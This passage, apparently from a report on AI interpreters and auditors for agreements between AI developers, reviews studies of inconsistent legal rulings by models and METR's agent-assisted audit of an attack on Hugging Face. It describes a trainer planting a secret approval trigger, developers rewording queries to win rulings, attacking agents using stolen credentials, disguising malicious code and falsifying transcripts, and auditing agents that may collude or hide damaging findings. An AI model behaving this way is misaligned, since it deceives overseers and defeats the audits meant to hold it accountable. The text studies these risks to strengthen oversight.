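For coordination alone, 80% may be enough, since enforcers in Hadfield and Weingast's model can benefit from an interpreter they often disagree with. But a developer can easily exploit a shared mistake. If it discovers a risk that its own copy overlooks, it knows that every overseer's copy overlooks that risk too. It can also privately try thousands of descriptions of the same conduct and submit one that the interpreter approves.

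### How consistently do models read legal texts?

Even one model can give different answers to the same question. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three models on 500 questions about which of two parties should win a dispute. When asked again, the models gave inconsistent answers to 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of the questions. A legal expert reviewed pairs of contradictory answers and found no unsound analysis. All three models were inconsistent on 24 questions, about twice as many as expected if their inconsistencies were unrelated. So some questions were difficult for all three, but most of the inconsistency was specific to individual models.

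Copies of a model can give different rulings partly for technical reasons. Models usually choose their words partly at random. Even without this randomness, computers add rounded numbers in an order that can vary with their workload, and the order can change the result. Engineers can make a run repeat exactly by keeping the software, hardware and random numbers the same. All copies would then agree, but their shared ruling on a close question might still be nearly arbitrary.

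The wording of a question also affects a model's answer. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) put questions about legal meaning to models in nine wordings with the same content, and every model gave inconsistent answers. For two versions of one Llama model, a single change of wording moved the share of cases classed as "covered" by 44 and 46 percentage points. The paper warns of "prompt shopping", in which someone rewords a question until the model gives the desired answer. An agreement would therefore have to specify the wording of the question as well as the model.

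Those tests used models that are now old, but newer ones have the same weakness. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 AI judges from six providers on four general tasks, none specifically legal, using pairs of instructions that differed only in wording. To account for random variation, it compared each judge's agreement across reworded instructions with its agreement across identical ones. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two the drop was large enough to matter in practice.

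Different models can agree with each other too much on questions that the rules leave open. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three trained examiners and 26 AI judges graded the same 15 answers to Thailand's bar exam. The examiners and models largely agreed where the marking rules were explicit. But the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings where the rules didn't specify how to grade the reasoning, and none of the 26 models reproduced the minority reading, whatever their maker, size or price. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a panel of models from different companies could rule unanimously on a question that divides experts.

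*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found something similar with cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three AI judges grading legal reasoning agreed with each other far more than the three human annotators did. The paper concludes that "reliability is not validity". The quality of a model's reasoning was also almost unrelated to whether it had predicted the court's decision correctly. By contrast, *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found that models often disagreed about the same human rights document, while an expert's judgments were stable. That study covered only 30 documents, too few for reliable scores.

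Models also agree with people least on the questions where people disagree with each other. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) compared how people and models answered 14 questions about leanings in legal philosophy. On the five questions where people agreed most, models and people gave the same answer 75% to 79% of the time. On the two where people agreed least, the figures were 48% and 54%. This is partly unavoidable, because no model can agree with everyone when people disagree, but parties most need a ruling on such questions.

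A few judges have consulted AI models about the meaning of words. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) cites the American judge Kevin Newsom, who asked ChatGPT about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping", and points out that such a question assumes there is one correct answer. When a rule is open to more than one reading, a single confident answer from a model amounts to a policy choice, and the parties may not notice.

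These results support only a limited role for AI interpreters. Parties could put a case to several models in several agreed wordings, accept a unanimous answer where the rule is explicit, and refer everything else to people. The models may agree even on cases the rule doesn't address, so people would also have to decide which cases it covers.

### Who trained the interpreter?

Whoever trains the interpreter can influence every ruling it makes. *Treaty-Following AI* points out that companies shape their models' responses through training, hidden instructions and filters, and that a model from a particular government would also arouse suspicion. If OpenAI supplied the interpreter, Anthropic would want to check its rulings on OpenAI's conduct. A dishonest trainer could plant a secret phrase that makes the model approve any plan containing it, and every overseer's copy would have the same flaw.

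The parties could choose a model to interpret the agreement by testing candidates on past cases that human experts had decided. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* warns that picking the model that best matches a panel builds in the panel's majority view. Someone also has to choose the experts. When the model becomes outdated, whoever controls its replacement can change what the agreement requires without amending the text.

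Leskelä suggests that several parties could build an arbitrator together, so that none of them could secretly bias it. It would probably need far more computing power than the systems it judged, so the parties would pay for it only if the agreements it made possible were valuable enough. A cheaper arrangement would use existing trust. If A can check B's system because the two share components, and B trusts C from past dealings, A and C can verify an agreement through B. But confidence falls with each link. If every link is 90% reliable and failures are independent, a chain of two is 81% reliable and a chain of five only 59%. Nobody has tested either idea on a real dispute between frontier developers.

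### AI agents as auditors

Copies of AI systems have already worked as auditors. After the attack on Hugging Face, three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, with about 1,300 transcripts to examine. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If the transcripts averaged 3 million tokens, one person reading full-time at normal speed would need almost 100 years to finish them.

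The investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and these agents often directed other agents. The agents wrote well over 1,000 pages. METR judged that a similar investigation in the same time would have been "completely infeasible" without AI, but it also reported three problems.

The agents made mistakes that the investigators took some time to catch. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. METR expected that other errors remained. It thought a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors.

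The reviewing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. The reviewing agent that analysed this episode did not make the deception clear. A second reviewer then suggested that the first may have been too harsh, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

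METR noticed no specific case of its agents lying, but could not rule it out. The investigators were using copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which also made up about 5% of the attacking agents. Copies can be quick to cooperate. During the attack, agents with the same task formed teams, and agents often understood messages that seemed too cryptic for anyone without more context. METR thought this might be because they were instances of the same or similar models. Such familiarity could help an AI auditor understand the model it is auditing, but it could also make it easier for them to collude.

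People can check some of this work by sampling. The investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. Sampling works well for a question like this, which has a definite answer, but it is poor protection against deliberate concealment. Suppose AI auditors report on 1,000 transcripts and people reread 20 of them. If 5% of the reports contain a serious error, they have a 64% chance of finding at least one. If the auditors misreport only the most damaging transcript, the chance of finding that error is 2%.

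Even honest auditors need accurate records. The attacking agents had falsified entries in more than 7% of the transcripts, though the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot.

AI auditors can also make a small team more dependent on the company it is investigating. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of computing for free and limited how fast the investigators could use it. It raised the limit at their request from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute over the three visits, but a less cooperative company could have refused.

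A team could reduce some of these problems by using another developer's model, which might share fewer flaws with the system being audited. But the developer under review may not want a rival's model to read its transcripts. An open-weight model running on the developer's own premises would keep them private, but it would probably be less capable. The team could also hide known breaches among the records and count how many the auditors find. If they find 18 out of 20, the team has a rough measure of their reliability, at least for the kinds of breach it planted.
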